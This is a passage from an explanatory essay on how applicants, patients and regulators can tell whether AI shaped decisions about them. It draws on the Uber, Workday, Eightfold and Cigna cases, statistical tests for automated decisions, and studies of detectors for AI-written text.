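Uber disputes the central finding. It told Sterling that its policies include human reviews and a chance to challenge suspensions, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. The authority says Uber did automate them for drivers with persistently low ratings. After five years, the company and an investigator with legal powers still disagree about whether a person took part. Ruth would want to know the same thing about her own rejection, but she would have only the word of the company that rejected her.

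Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, notes that this figure covers one year and leaves out the fraud suspensions, and that the authority has not published a total. The authority calculated the fine from Uber's worldwide turnover, which was about €44.5 billion in 2025. The fine is a little under half the legal maximum of 4%, which would have been about €1.78 billion. It is hard to guess whether a court will think this fair if the total turns out to be a few hundred accounts. Sterling points out that large European fines are often reduced or overturned on appeal.

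If the fine stands, though, it gives other large companies a stronger financial reason to comply. Suppose human reviews and clear notices would have cost Uber €10 million, an invented figure. With an €825 million fine, skipping them would save money on average only if the chance of being fined was below about 1.2%. New York's penalties of up to $1,500 a day are far smaller for most employers.

The drivers also had advantages that applicants lack. They knew immediately that something had happened because the app stopped working. They had years of records in Uber's systems, colleagues in the same position, an association that could interpret the files, and a national organisation that could sign the complaint. Ruth doesn't know the name of any of the other 9,999 applicants. If she complained alone, the regulator would have only her email and her suspicion to go on, and it might reasonably give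 other cases priority.

A regulator could also investigate without waiting for a complaint. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports that New York City's enforcement agency has moved to proactive investigations since January 2026 and has issued its first real fines for breaches of the hiring law. That would be a sharp change from what the agency told the State Comptroller, but Mills writes for a small AI news site and doesn't name any of the companies fined.

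### Suing

In an American civil case, a stage called discovery lets each side make the other hand over relevant documents, answer written questions and testify under oath. Ruth's lawyer could use it to get the weights that the recruiter set, the log of who opened which file, and any emails in which managers agreed to ignore the reds. No access request is likely to produce all of that. But the defendant can usually ask the judge to dismiss the case first, and the judge then decides whether the alleged facts, if true, would show that the law was broken. The plaintiff therefore has to describe the hidden system in enough detail to get past this step before seeing it.

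Applicants can sometimes find clues from outside, such as a vendor's name in the web address of an online application form. The name shows that the employer bought the software, but not that anybody used its scores. Even if a case reaches discovery, the court may let the defendant keep its documents confidential, and a settlement may end the case before other applicants learn anything.

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik are trying to make disclosure a legal right for applicants. They sued Eightfold AI, whose hiring software is used by large companies such as Microsoft and PayPal, according to Fortune (2026). Their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* alleges that Eightfold collects sensitive and often inaccurate information about job applicants and scores them from 0 to 5 for employers. According to TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold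 AI lawsuit* (2026), the system draws on applicants' résumés, public professional information, employers' data and proprietary data sets, and a person may never read low-ranked applications. The plaintiffs also allege that it applies labels such as "team player" and "introvert", according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026).

Kistler and Bhaumik argue that the scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, the law that also governs credit files and background checks. Unlike the plaintiffs in Mobley v. Workday, who allege discrimination, they do not have to show that the scores were biased. If the scores are consumer reports, employers must tell applicants in a separate document that they may obtain a report, and get written permission. Before rejecting an applicant because of a report, they must send the applicant a copy.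 After the rejection, they must name the company that produced the report, and the applicant can dispute any errors.

This would give applicants more than any of the hiring laws described so far. A copy of the report would show Ruth the score itself before the company finally rejected her, whereas Colorado's notice comes only after the rejection. But the law requires employers to provide the copy only when they base the rejection at least partly on the report, so an employer could still say that the recruiter ignored it.

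The argument depends on whether Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency, which assembles or evaluates information about people in order to supply reports to others, or just a software supplier. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), Eightfold denies doing what such an agency does. It describes its product as software that employers build into their own systems, for internal use, to analyse what applicants themselves provide.

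Eightfold has a good case if its software only compares a CV with a job description, because the employer could do the same with its own staff. The company looks much more like a background-check company if the software adds facts that neither the applicant nor the employer supplied. The plaintiffs' lawyers, Outten & Golden, allege that it does this by scraping large amounts of data from outside sources, much of it inaccurate. Discovery could settle the question quickly, but the case has to reach that stage first. SCHUFA, the German credit agency, tried a similar defence in the EU's Court of Justice and lost.

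The plaintiffs would have had more official support in 2024, when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency for consumer finance, stated that the act covered algorithmic scores used in hiring. The Bureau withdrew that guidance in 2025, Built In reports. The suit began in a California state court on 20 January 2026 and moved to federal court on 2 March, according to a timeline from AI CERTs, a certification company. In April, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss it. On 1 October, Mills still described the legal question as open.

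In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the American health insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to check whether the diagnosis on each claim matched the procedures Cigna would pay for. If it did not, a company doctor could sign the refusal without opening the patient's file. Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Patients sued in July 2023 in Kisting-Leung v. Cigna, arguing that their plans promised a real decision by a doctor.

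The patients could not have discovered the 1.2-second figure from their letters. ProPublica got it from internal documents and former employees, so the lawsuit started with facts that plaintiffs ordinarily need discovery to get. The case has still been slow. The judge let part of it go ahead in March 2025. The court's *Minute Order* (2026) from April gave the plaintiffs until 15 October 2026 to ask for class certification, which would let them sue on behalf of everyone affected, and Cigna until 23 December to oppose it. Work on expert evidence, which comes before any trial, runs until 25 March 2027, more than three and a half years after the suit began.

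Cigna says that PxDx is a simple sorting tool that involves no AI. If so, it works much like a kill question, and the patients' complaint is about the doctors. Lawsuits over "algorithms" will sometimes turn out to be about people's decisions instead, since plaintiffs have to describe the system before they see it.

### Registers, records requests and leaks

People dealing with public agencies can sometimes look the answer up. New York City agencies must report their algorithmic tools every year, and the city publishes the results. The city's technology office says the March 2026 report listed a record number of tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

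The State Comptroller's auditors were more critical. In 2023 they examined a sample of agencies, including the police and the child welfare agency, and described the city's approach to AI as "incomplete and ad hoc". Their follow-up found that by April 2026 the city had only partly carried out the recommendations. It had defined AI, issued preliminary guidance on generative AI and begun assessing the risks of its tools. But some risk assessments were voluntary, and the inventory still depended on agencies reporting their own tools.

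A parent under investigation by the child welfare agency can search the report for a risk-scoring tool. If one is listed, the parent learns that the agency has such a tool, but not whether a caseworker used it on this family. If none is listed, the agency may not have one or may not have reported it. The parent also had no formal process for raising a concern about an AI system with the city, according to the Comptroller. The City Council has ordered a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, due by June, that would take complaints. City Hall said over the summer that the budget included six positions for the office, but had announced nothing more by early September.

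The UK has a register with more useful entries, but it had very few at first. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, government departments publish a record for each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public. The record explains what the tool does, what data it uses and how staff use its output. Government policy has required this since early 2024, but no statute does. The register held 33 records in January 2025, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. It has grown since, but outsiders cannot tell how many tools are missing, and even a complete register would describe systems rather than individual decisions.

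Freedom-of-information laws let people ask public bodies for documents that aren't in any register. In 2024 the Public Law Project, a legal charity, used such a request to get an internal assessment of a machine-learning system that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions used to look for fraud in claims for benefit advances. The assessment found that the system wrongly selected people from some groups more often than others, but the department blacked out the names of the groups. A claimant who read about it would know that a model might have picked out their claim, but would have to make an access request to learn more. These laws don't usually cover private employers, lenders or insurers, so they would not help Ruth unless she had applied for a public-sector job.

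Journalists and whistleblowers can find out what private companies do, as the Cigna case shows. A whistleblower may be the only source who can describe what staff actually do, such as clicking through a batch of denials when the written policy requires careful review. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower protection law has covered people who report breaches of the AI Act. But a recruiter who notices that nobody reads the applications marked red may not know that this matters legally, and if the employer is breaking no rule, staff have no breach to report.

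### Asking without a suspicion

Almost all of these routes depend on someone already suspecting that AI was used, and even a register helps only people who think to search it. The exceptions are journalism, whistleblowing and unprompted inspections by regulators, none of which an applicant can control.

She could avoid the problem by sending an access request to everyone who turns her down. Suppose 50 employers do so over a year, and each request takes 20 minutes including reminders, or about 17 hours in all. Suppose also that 30 of the 50 scored applicants with AI, and ten of those kept her score and send it to her. She would then know that those ten used AI. Of the other 40, 20 would have used it and 20 would not, so a reply without a score would lower her estimate of the chance that an employer used AI only from 60% to 50%.

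Few people would spend seventeen hours on jobs they did not get, as she did, just on principle. The Uber drivers had blocked accounts that needed explaining, while most rejected applicants know only that they were turned down.

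## Can AI use be inferred from the pattern of decisions?

Ruth could analyse little about her rejection except when it arrived. Someone with hundreds of decisions can also check whether the same file gets the same answer twice, where the answers change, and whether different organisations make the same mistakes. Any of these patterns is weaker evidence of AI if other causes often produce it too.

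### A rejection at 1:50 a.m.

Derek Mobley applied for a customer service job at the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at employers that use Workday's recruitment software and been rejected every time. In 2023 he sued Workday, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

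Workday asked the court to dismiss the case. In the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin let most of the discrimination claims go ahead, but not the claims of intentional discrimination. She held that the night-time emails gave rise to "a plausible inference that the decision was automated". She also held that the number and timing of the rejections, together with Mobley's allegations about biased training data, supported the claim that the software was rejecting him for something other than his qualifications.

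Plausibility is a low bar, requiring only more than a bare possibility that the defendant broke the law. Timing can therefore help an applicant reach discovery, but the ruling does not establish that AI rejected Mobley. Timing is also a clue for only some of his applications. He applied for a Hewlett Packard job that closely matched the contract work he was already doing there, and was rejected the following month.

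Workday offered other explanations in 2025, when it opposed letting other applicants join the case. An employer can set the software to reject everyone who says they won't relocate, and to send the email immediately or later, a feature that Workday says has nothing to do with AI. Recruiters can also sort applicants into groups and send mass rejections. Four people who had joined Mobley reported rejections outside business hours, but none gave the employer's time zone. When it is 1:50 a.m. in New York, it is around midday in India, where some American companies have recruitment staff. See and Tyman (2024), two lawyers at a firm that represents employers, similarly pointed out in *Mobley v. Workday* that the quick rejection might have come from simple "knockout" criteria or minimum qualifications.

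Software of any kind decides quickly, so Mobley's 55-minute wait probably reflects a scheduled batch of emails or a deliberate delay. Timing is much more useful for telling software from a person reading carefully than for telling AI from a fixed rule.

The Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) made the same distinction. It allowed people over 40 to join the age claim if Workday's AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. People filtered out only by criteria the employer chose cannot join, because the software did no more than a spreadsheet would. Applicants cannot tell from a midnight email which group they are in. Workday can come much closer to knowing; it has acknowledged that it can see which customers have switched on its AI features. With a customer's consent, it can also identify the score that one of those features, Candidate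 Skills Match, gave an applicant.

More than 15,000 people have joined the lawsuit against Workday. In March 2026 the court rejected Workday's argument that job applicants cannot bring this type of age claim, according to the employment lawyer Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. In June it let most of an amended complaint proceed, including claims under California law, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday says the claims are false and that its tools do not make hiring decisions.

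On 10 November Workday filed two motions asking the judge to break up the age group and refuse the wider classes the plaintiffs want, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues there is "no evidence" that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. It adds that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's AI rejected anyone.

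If Workday's count is right, about 18% of those employers had a disputed feature turned on. That is a rough base rate for someone who knows only that a rejection came through Workday, but it counts employers rather than applications, and some of the other 500 may have used AI from another vendor. The point about identical outcomes is weaker than it sounds, because most applications end in rejection or silence anyway. Both groups of employers would produce many rejections and many silences even if the AI features made rejection more likely.

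A better test would compare how often the two groups of employers sent rejections within an hour at night. Suppose the rate was 30% at the 112 employers and 3% at the 500. Such a rejection would then raise the chance that the employer had a feature on from 18% to about 69%. If the rate was 30% in both groups, the applicant could learn nothing about AI from the email. The parties might be able to make this comparison with the records from discovery, but an applicant could not.

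### 1.2 seconds a claim

How long a human reviewer spent on a decision is stronger evidence than when the decision was sent. A midnight email might come from a recruiter in another time zone, but the 1.2 seconds per claim that ProPublica reported for Cigna's doctors is too short to read a medical file. At that rate, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that signing off 50 refusals at once took about ten seconds.

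Even so, the 1.2-second figure doesn't show that AI was involved, because a lookup table is enough to check a diagnosis against a list of approved procedures. The EU's rules on solely automated decisions apply whether or not the software uses AI, so a European patient with that figure would have a strong argument that the insurer owed an explanation.

Even without a leaked figure, a hospital that submits thousands of claims might notice 400 refusals arriving in the same minute, which would be worth asking about. But a doctor could have reviewed those claims over a week and had software send all the letters on Friday.

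### Identical answers and sudden jumps

A recruiter may reject a CV on Monday and accept the same one on Thursday, but a scoring model normally gives the same file the same score. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, relied on this consistency to study pymetrics, a company whose software had job applicants play online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed.

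A model turned each applicant's results into a score between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.5 meant "do not recommend". The researchers treated a score below 0.5 as a rejection because positions received an average of 2,404 applications, too many for people to read them all. Because the models give the same score for the same input, pymetrics could run a sample of 939 past applicants through 495 models, including models for jobs they had never applied for. A similar test with human hiring managers could not reliably show what they would have decided in the original year.

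Matching scores from different employers can be very strong evidence that software produced them, if the applicant gets to see them. Employers sometimes shared a pymetrics model, and an applicant to two such employers got an identical score from both. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models used at more than one company, linking 142 pairs of employers. If an applicant sent access requests to two companies and each disclosed a score of 0.437, she could be fairly sure that one system had produced both, because two recruiters would be very unlikely to agree to three decimal places. She could not tell from the score whether the system was a trained model or a simple formula, although the vendor's name might settle that.

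Erratic decisions by an employer don't show that people made them, because large language models can be inconsistent too. They often choose among likely next words partly at random, so the same model may rate a CV 3 out of 5 one time and 4 the next. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* that these models can also be sensitive to the exact wording of their instructions.

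Cut-offs leave a different pattern. Applicants who score 0.49 and 0.51 are almost identical, but pymetrics classed the first as not recommended and the second as recommended. Someone with the scores and outcomes can plot the share of applicants interviewed at each score. Suppose an employer interviews 4% of applicants who score 57 to 59 out of 100, and 45% of those who score 60 to 62. If recruiters really weighed every application, they might still favour higher scores, but the interview rate would probably rise gradually. If an AI model produced the scores, the jump at 60 is good evidence that AI shaped the decisions, even if the employer can prove that a person clicked "reject" each time.

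If the score is not an AI score, the same cliff shows only that somebody followed a rule. American mortgage lending had a well-known cliff at a credit score of 620, which came from industry guidelines. In 2010 the economist Benjamin Keys and colleagues reported that lenders had sold investors about twice as many low-documentation loans with scores just above 620 as just below it. A human underwriter following the guidelines would produce that jump as reliably as a computer. The investigator also has to know where to look for cliffs, because pymetrics' clients used different numbers of categories. Some used two, some used three (red, yellow and green), and others used five.

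### When one applicant fails everywhere

If many employers buy their screening from one vendor, the same people may be rejected by all of them. Bommasani and colleagues could test this because pymetrics gave them records of about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The models rejected an average of 41.8% of applications per position. If rejections had been independent at that rate, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would have been rejected from all four. The actual share was 10%, and 4% of those who applied to ten positions were rejected from all ten.

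My arithmetic for four positions ignores that some positions reject more people than others. The study's baseline accounts for this, and total failure was still more common than chance would produce, however many positions people applied to. The researchers ran the same calculation on an earlier experiment, in which other researchers had sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. There, the rate of total failure was almost exactly what independent decisions would produce.

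The contrast is suggestive, but differences between the applicants make it harder to use for detecting AI. Real applicants differ in ability, and several human recruiters reading the same weak CV would tend to agree about it. The invented applicants were designed to be equally appealing, so those companies had no weak candidate to agree on. Some of the extra agreement at pymetrics may therefore come from the applicants and some from the software. Part of it also comes from the product's unusual practice of storing people's game results and reusing them for 330 days, so one poor result could affect many applications.

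Being rejected everywhere is therefore a poor clue that AI shaped the decisions about an individual, because employers reject most people with or without it. About 24% of the invented applications in the earlier experiment led to a call back. An ordinary applicant with the same chance at each of ten independent employers would fail at all ten about 6% of the time, compared with 4% at pymetrics. The comparison is loose because a call back is harder to get than a recommendation from a screening tool, but this makes it even harder to infer AI use from rejections.

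A hundred failures seem to be stronger evidence than ten, but how much stronger depends on the applicant's usual success rate. Someone who succeeds with 5% of applications has a 0.6% chance of failing 100 times in a row, but at a 2% success rate the chance is 13%. Workday noted in its brief that Mobley testified to having no documentation or recollection of any applications beyond 20. If only those 20 can be proved, even an applicant with a 5% success rate would have a 36% chance of failing every time.

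Shared mistakes are better evidence of AI use than shared rejections. Suppose four employers reject Ruth, each saying that she has only one year of experience, when she has eleven. Four recruiters would be unlikely to make that mistake separately, but a program that misreads "11" as "1" would make it every time. Teachers detect copying the same way, by looking for identical wrong answers. Error patterns across groups could also trigger compulsory disclosure, as Cofone and Strandburg propose. However, the program in Ruth's case might be an ordinary text parser rather than AI, and few employers give a reason for rejecting someone.

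### Sending near-identical cases

An investigator can test for a pattern, rather than wait for one to appear, by sending a decision-maker near-identical cases and comparing the results. Researchers call these tests correspondence experiments and have used them for at least fifty years to look for discrimination in hiring and housing. They take one application, change only the name so that it suggests a different race or sex, and send out both versions. If the results differ consistently over many pairs, the name must be the cause.

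Gaebler and colleagues applied the method to language models. They obtained applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district through a public records request, and used the 801 that included both a résumé and a video interview. They made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes, and asked eight language models from OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic to rate them. Overall, the models rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than white ones.

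In that experiment the researchers knew that AI was making the ratings because they had sent the files to the models themselves. As far as they knew, the district used no algorithms. When an outsider tests an employer, a difference between the two versions shows that names matter, but not whether a person or AI is reading them, because people can also prefer some names over others.

A tester could compare the employer's preferences with those of known models, but the match would be weak. The effects that Gaebler and colleagues found were moderate and varied between models, and some other studies have found differences in the opposite direction. Detecting small effects also takes many applications. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between a 50% and a 55% success rate, a tester would need about 1,560 applications of each kind.

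A more promising approach is to test changes that should matter more to a machine than to a person. A tester might keep every fact in a CV but replace "ran a crew of six" with the job advertisement's phrase, "team leadership". If that repeatedly turned rejections into interviews, it would be reasonable to guess that software was involved. But a recruiter skimming for the advertisement's words would respond the same way, and so would a simple keyword filter.

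Prices are easier to test than job applications, because shoppers see the result immediately and without buying anything. In 2025 Consumer Reports and two advocacy groups, Groundwork Collaborative and More Perfect Union, had more than 400 volunteers in four American cities look up the same groceries on the delivery service Instacart. Within each test, the volunteers chose the same store at the same time. About three quarters of the items appeared at more than one price, some at as many as five, and the highest price for an item was up to 23% above the lowest.

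If two neighbours compare receipts from Tuesday and Thursday and find different prices, the shop may have changed its price on Wednesday. A change over time can't explain the difference when hundreds of people check the same carton of eggs at the same moment and see different prices. No shop assistant sets a separate price for each customer in real time, so software must have set these prices.

The test could not show what kind of software varied the prices. Instacart owns Eversight, which it bought in 2022 and whose AI tools help retailers experiment with prices. But Instacart said that the variations were random and did not use shoppers' personal data, and a program can pick one of five prices at random without AI. New York's label for algorithmic prices is required only when the seller uses personal data, so it would not apply to random prices. Later that December, Instacart stopped offering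 retailers these price tests.

The number of shoppers mattered as well. If a store shows half its customers a higher price, the chance that ten people checking together all see the same price is about 0.2%. But if only one customer in 20 gets the higher price, ten shoppers would all see the same price about 60% of the time, and it would take a hundred shoppers to find the difference reliably.

### Dating the arrival of pricing software

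Economists have a method for inferring when a firm started using pricing software, even if the firm never discloses it. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu (2024) used it on German petrol stations, which must report price changes almost immediately to a public database. Software that set petrol prices automatically became widely available in Germany in 2017, but there was no list of the stations that had bought it.

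The economists reasoned that a station's pricing would change when the software took over. They tracked how often each station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it reacted when a nearby rival changed its own. For each measure they looked for a structural break, a date after which the figures follow a different pattern. The method calculates, for every possible date, how much better two separate averages, before and after, fit the data than a single average for the whole period. It then keeps the date with the greatest improvement.

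Some date will always look best by chance, so the improvement has to pass a stricter test than if the economists had picked the date in advance. They also required breaks in at least two of the three measures within a few weeks of each other. A station would probably count as an adopter if, in May, it went from four price changes a day to nine and from reacting to rivals in two hours to reacting in 20 minutes.

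A new manager who likes to change prices often could produce the same breaks. But many of the breaks clustered around the time the software came on the market, and it would be strange for hundreds of stations to get such managers at about the same time. It is harder to say whether the software was AI, because automatic pricing can be very simple. In 2016, Le Chen, Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson identified more than 500 automated sellers on Amazon by finding prices that closely followed a target such as the lowest rival offer, and a one-line rule can set prices that way.

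The same idea could work for decisions about people if somebody had a long enough series of them. A hospital might find that one insurer averaged nine days to answer a claim until March and 40 minutes afterwards. The insurer might have introduced AI in March, or it might have stopped having staff read routine claims. Either way, the hospital would know which month to ask about, and a lawyer could ask for the contracts and emails from that spring instead of five years of documents.

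### Sending the same file twice

A tester can check consistency by submitting the same file twice. Suppose, using invented rates, that a human reviewer reverses her own decision on 20% of resubmitted files and a model does so on 2%. If a tester submits 20 files twice each and reversals are independent, the chance of seeing none is about 1% with the human reviewer and 67% with the model. The same calculation works for other rates.

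The chance that the reviewer would give the same answer to all 20 pairs is 0.8 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 1.2%. For the model it is 0.98 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 67%. The result is therefore about 58 times as likely if the model is deciding. If the tester thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance of AI, the new figure is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.67}{0.10 \times 0.67 + 0.90 \times 0.012} \approx 0.87$$

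or about 87%, once the rounding is taken out. The power comes entirely from repetition. One pair without a reversal would have raised the 10% only to 12%.

That figure assumes that the decider is either a model or an inconsistent reviewer. A fixed rule, such as rejecting anyone without a licence, never produces a reversal, and a person working through a strict checklist may reverse decisions as rarely as the model. The table adds both possibilities, with invented starting shares.

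| What makes the decision | Share before the test | Chance of no reversals in 20 pairs | Share after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 10% | 67% | 22% |
| Fixed rule | 10% | 100% | 33% |
| Person with a strict checklist | 20% | 67% | 43% |
| Person using judgement | 60% | 1.2% | 2% |

The test has almost ruled out a person using ordinary judgement, which matters if the employer has been telling applicants that experienced recruiters weigh every application. But the chance that AI is responsible is now 22% instead of 87%, because the model and the checklist fit the data equally well. Testing more pairs would not distinguish them, since both produce reversed decisions equally often.

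A different test might distinguish a trained model from a rule or a checklist. The tester could send 20 more pairs in which the second file states the same facts in different words. The result of a rule or checklist depends only on the facts, so it should hardly ever change. A trained model may respond to the wording as well. Suppose its answer changes on a quarter of reworded files. It would then produce exactly six changes in 20 pairs about 17% of the time, while a checklist user who makes mistakes on 2% of files would do so about twice in a million tests. Stable answers to identical files and unstable answers to reworded ones would be fairly clear evidence of a model. The test would not identify every model, since a language model that answers partly at random might also give different answers to identical files.

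If the files are all obviously strong or obviously weak, a human reviewer will rarely change her mind either. At a 5% reversal rate, 20 unreversed pairs raise the chance of AI from 10% to only 17% in the version with two possibilities, so the tester needs borderline cases. The reviewer might also recognise the second file, or the software might detect the duplicate and return its earlier answer. Pymetrics would have done something close to reusing an earlier answer, because it kept applicants' game results for 330 days.

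### Who can run the tests

Ruth could not do any of this with one rejection. Sending her application 20 times in pairs would look like spam, and inventing applicants to test an employer could break a site's terms of use and waste the time of any recruiter who reads the files. Reuters, in the report carried by Claims Journal, found little litigation over employers' AI tools. Experts say this may be partly because many applicants don't know when employers use them.

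Groups can find patterns that one person would miss. If a union collected 500 members' rejections from one employer and found that 430 had arrived exactly 72 hours after the application, it would know that software had sent them and that the employer had not spent the three days considering each application. The union would still have to find out whether the decisions were automated too, but it would have something specific to ask about. Drivers could pool the times at which an app suspended their accounts, and hospitals could pool the dates and reasons of an insurer's refusals.

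Researchers can work on a much larger scale if a company shares its data. Pymetrics gave Bommasani and colleagues data under an agreement that kept proprietary information about companies confidential but gave pymetrics no power to veto the findings. Access ended in December 2025. The study shows how one vendor's models behaved, but it was not designed to let an individual applicant find out which of 156 employers had used them. Few vendors have an obvious reason to share data in this way.

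Regulators are best placed to infer AI use this way, since they can use a weak test to decide whom to question and then demand the records. Suppose a regulator sends paired applications to 400 employers, 80 of which use AI, and its test correctly flags 60 of those and wrongly flags 32 of the others. About a third of the flags are wrong, which is too many for public accusations. But the regulator could reasonably write to all 92 employers to ask what software they use, since the 32 wrongly flagged would lose only an hour or so answering.

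## Can AI use be detected in the written reasons?

A single rejection can't show a pattern, but if it comes with reasons, their wording may be evidence. Ruth's email doesn't help because the company sends the same few lines to everybody. If she asks for feedback and receives 300 words about her experience and her answers, she has something to examine, as does a student with comments on an essay, a claimant with a refusal letter or a litigant with a judge's ruling.

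Most of the good evidence comes from the peer review of research papers, where the decision affects the author, who usually never learns the reviewers' names. The big machine-learning conferences collect tens of thousands of reviews a year, and some publish them. Researchers also have a large sample of reviews from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which people almost certainly wrote without AI help.

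### How a detector judges style

A language model favours likely next words, so its text tends to be predictable to another language model. Some detectors run a text through a model, record how likely the model rated each word, and flag writing that is predictable throughout. But people also write predictably when a form or a legal department dictates the wording, so a detector of this kind could flag a refusal letter that a person wrote.

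The leading commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, are classifiers trained to tell human writing from AI versions of similar material. Pangram divides a long document into windows of roughly 250 to 350 words and estimates the probability that each contains AI text. Its score is the percentage of windows where that probability is above 0.75, according to the organisers of a track at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2026), who used the tool. A score of 100% means that AI probably contributed to every part of the document, though a person may still have written many of the words. Ruth's 300 words of feedback would fill one window, so the result would rest on a single estimate.

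### How often detectors are wrong

Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested five detectors on 50,156 reviews. They started with 3,499 human reviews from 2017 or earlier, then had language models polish them and write new reviews of the same papers. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, ran a similar test on 642 research abstracts. The table gives their results for abstracts from 2013 to 2015, before chatbots could have helped write them.

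| Test | Detector | Human text wrongly flagged | Human text flagged after AI reworded it | Fully AI-written text caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues, reviews | Pangram | 0% | 3.1% | 98.3% |
| Saha and colleagues, reviews | GPTZero | 1% | 3.4% | 95.8% |
| Karr and colleagues, abstracts | Pangram | 0% | 64% | 97% |
| Karr and colleagues, abstracts | GPTZero | 0% | 38% | 84% |

These detectors are now very good on text that nobody has run through AI. Free detectors do worse, and the best free one that Saha and colleagues tried caught only about 70% of fully AI-written reviews.

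A detector that makes no errors on $n$ texts could still have a true error rate as high as about $3/n$, at the usual 95% confidence. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero correctly classified all 200 human texts in its sample, so their true error rates on human text could be as high as 1.5%. Pangram's error-free result on 3,499 reviews is much stronger evidence, since it limits the rate to about 0.09%. The true rate could still be higher, because the old reviews are public and Pangram may have trained on some of them.

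Even a low false positive rate can lead to many wrong accusations when a detector checks many reviews. If a conference receives 80,000 reviews and people wrote all of them, a detector with a 1% false positive rate would flag 800, so the organisers could wrongly accuse up to 800 people. At a rate of 0.09%, it would still flag about 70. The problem is milder for one author with one suspicious review. If AI wrote 10% of reviews and the detector performed like GPTZero in the first test, about 9% of its flags would be wrong. If AI wrote 2% of reviews, about a third would be wrong.

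The result also depends on which labels count as a flag. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested the detectors on university application essays that predate ChatGPT. GPTZero's false positive rate was very low for its "AI" label, but counting "mixed" labels and low-confidence results as well raised it about tenfold. Detectors can also disagree with each other. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that GPTZero classified as human 108 of 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI-written.

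### Why polishing looks like drafting

The middle column of figures in the table matters most to someone who has received a decision letter, because staff often write something themselves and then ask a chatbot to improve it. A detector analyses only the final wording. When a model polishes a paragraph, it replaces some of the writer's words with ones it rates as likely, which leaves the same traces as when it writes the whole text.

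How many traces a model leaves depends on its instructions. Saha and colleagues told the models to preserve the content and discarded any result more than 25% longer than the original, and about 3% of the polished reviews were labelled "AI". With looser instructions, models sometimes added their own points, and Pangram labelled around 20% of those reviews as "AI". Karr and colleagues asked for better, more human-sounding prose with at least some changes, and got the much higher figures in the table. Asking a chatbot to "make this sound more professional" is probably closer to Karr and colleagues' experiment.

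Detectors can also miss AI-written text. Karr and colleagues ran the AI-written abstracts through a "humanizer", a commercial tool that rewrites text to get past detectors, and fewer than 4% were still flagged. Saha and colleagues used the same company's tool on reviews, and Pangram still labelled 93% of them as AI or mixed. The difference may come from the length of the texts or the version of the tool. A deployer that wants to hide its use of AI therefore has a fair chance of succeeding, and detectors may still flag a letter that an employee tidied up with AI without trying to hide it.

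One way around this problem is to examine what the text claims instead of how it sounds. In *Sem-Detect*, Duarte, Tufts and colleagues (2026) had several language models review the same paper and found that the models tended to make the same points, while human reviewers raised more unusual ones. Their detector splits a review into separate claims and measures how similar each is to a claim in the AI reviews. Polishing changes the wording but mostly preserves the claims. In their main test, the detector identified 91% of fully AI-written reviews and mislabelled fewer than 3.5% of polished reviews as fully AI-written.

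Ruth could try a crude version by giving her CV and the job advertisement to several chatbots and comparing their assessments with her feedback. If all the chatbots' assessments and the employer's feedback mentioned that she had never managed a budget, the match would mean little, because a competent recruiter would notice that too. The method works only if the reasons are long enough to contain something that a person might have missed or added.

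### One conference, two estimates

In November 2025, *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) applied Pangram's newest model to every review for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes its reviews. The model classified 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. ICLR let reviewers use AI for spelling and grammar but considered an entirely AI-written review a possible breach of its code of ethics.

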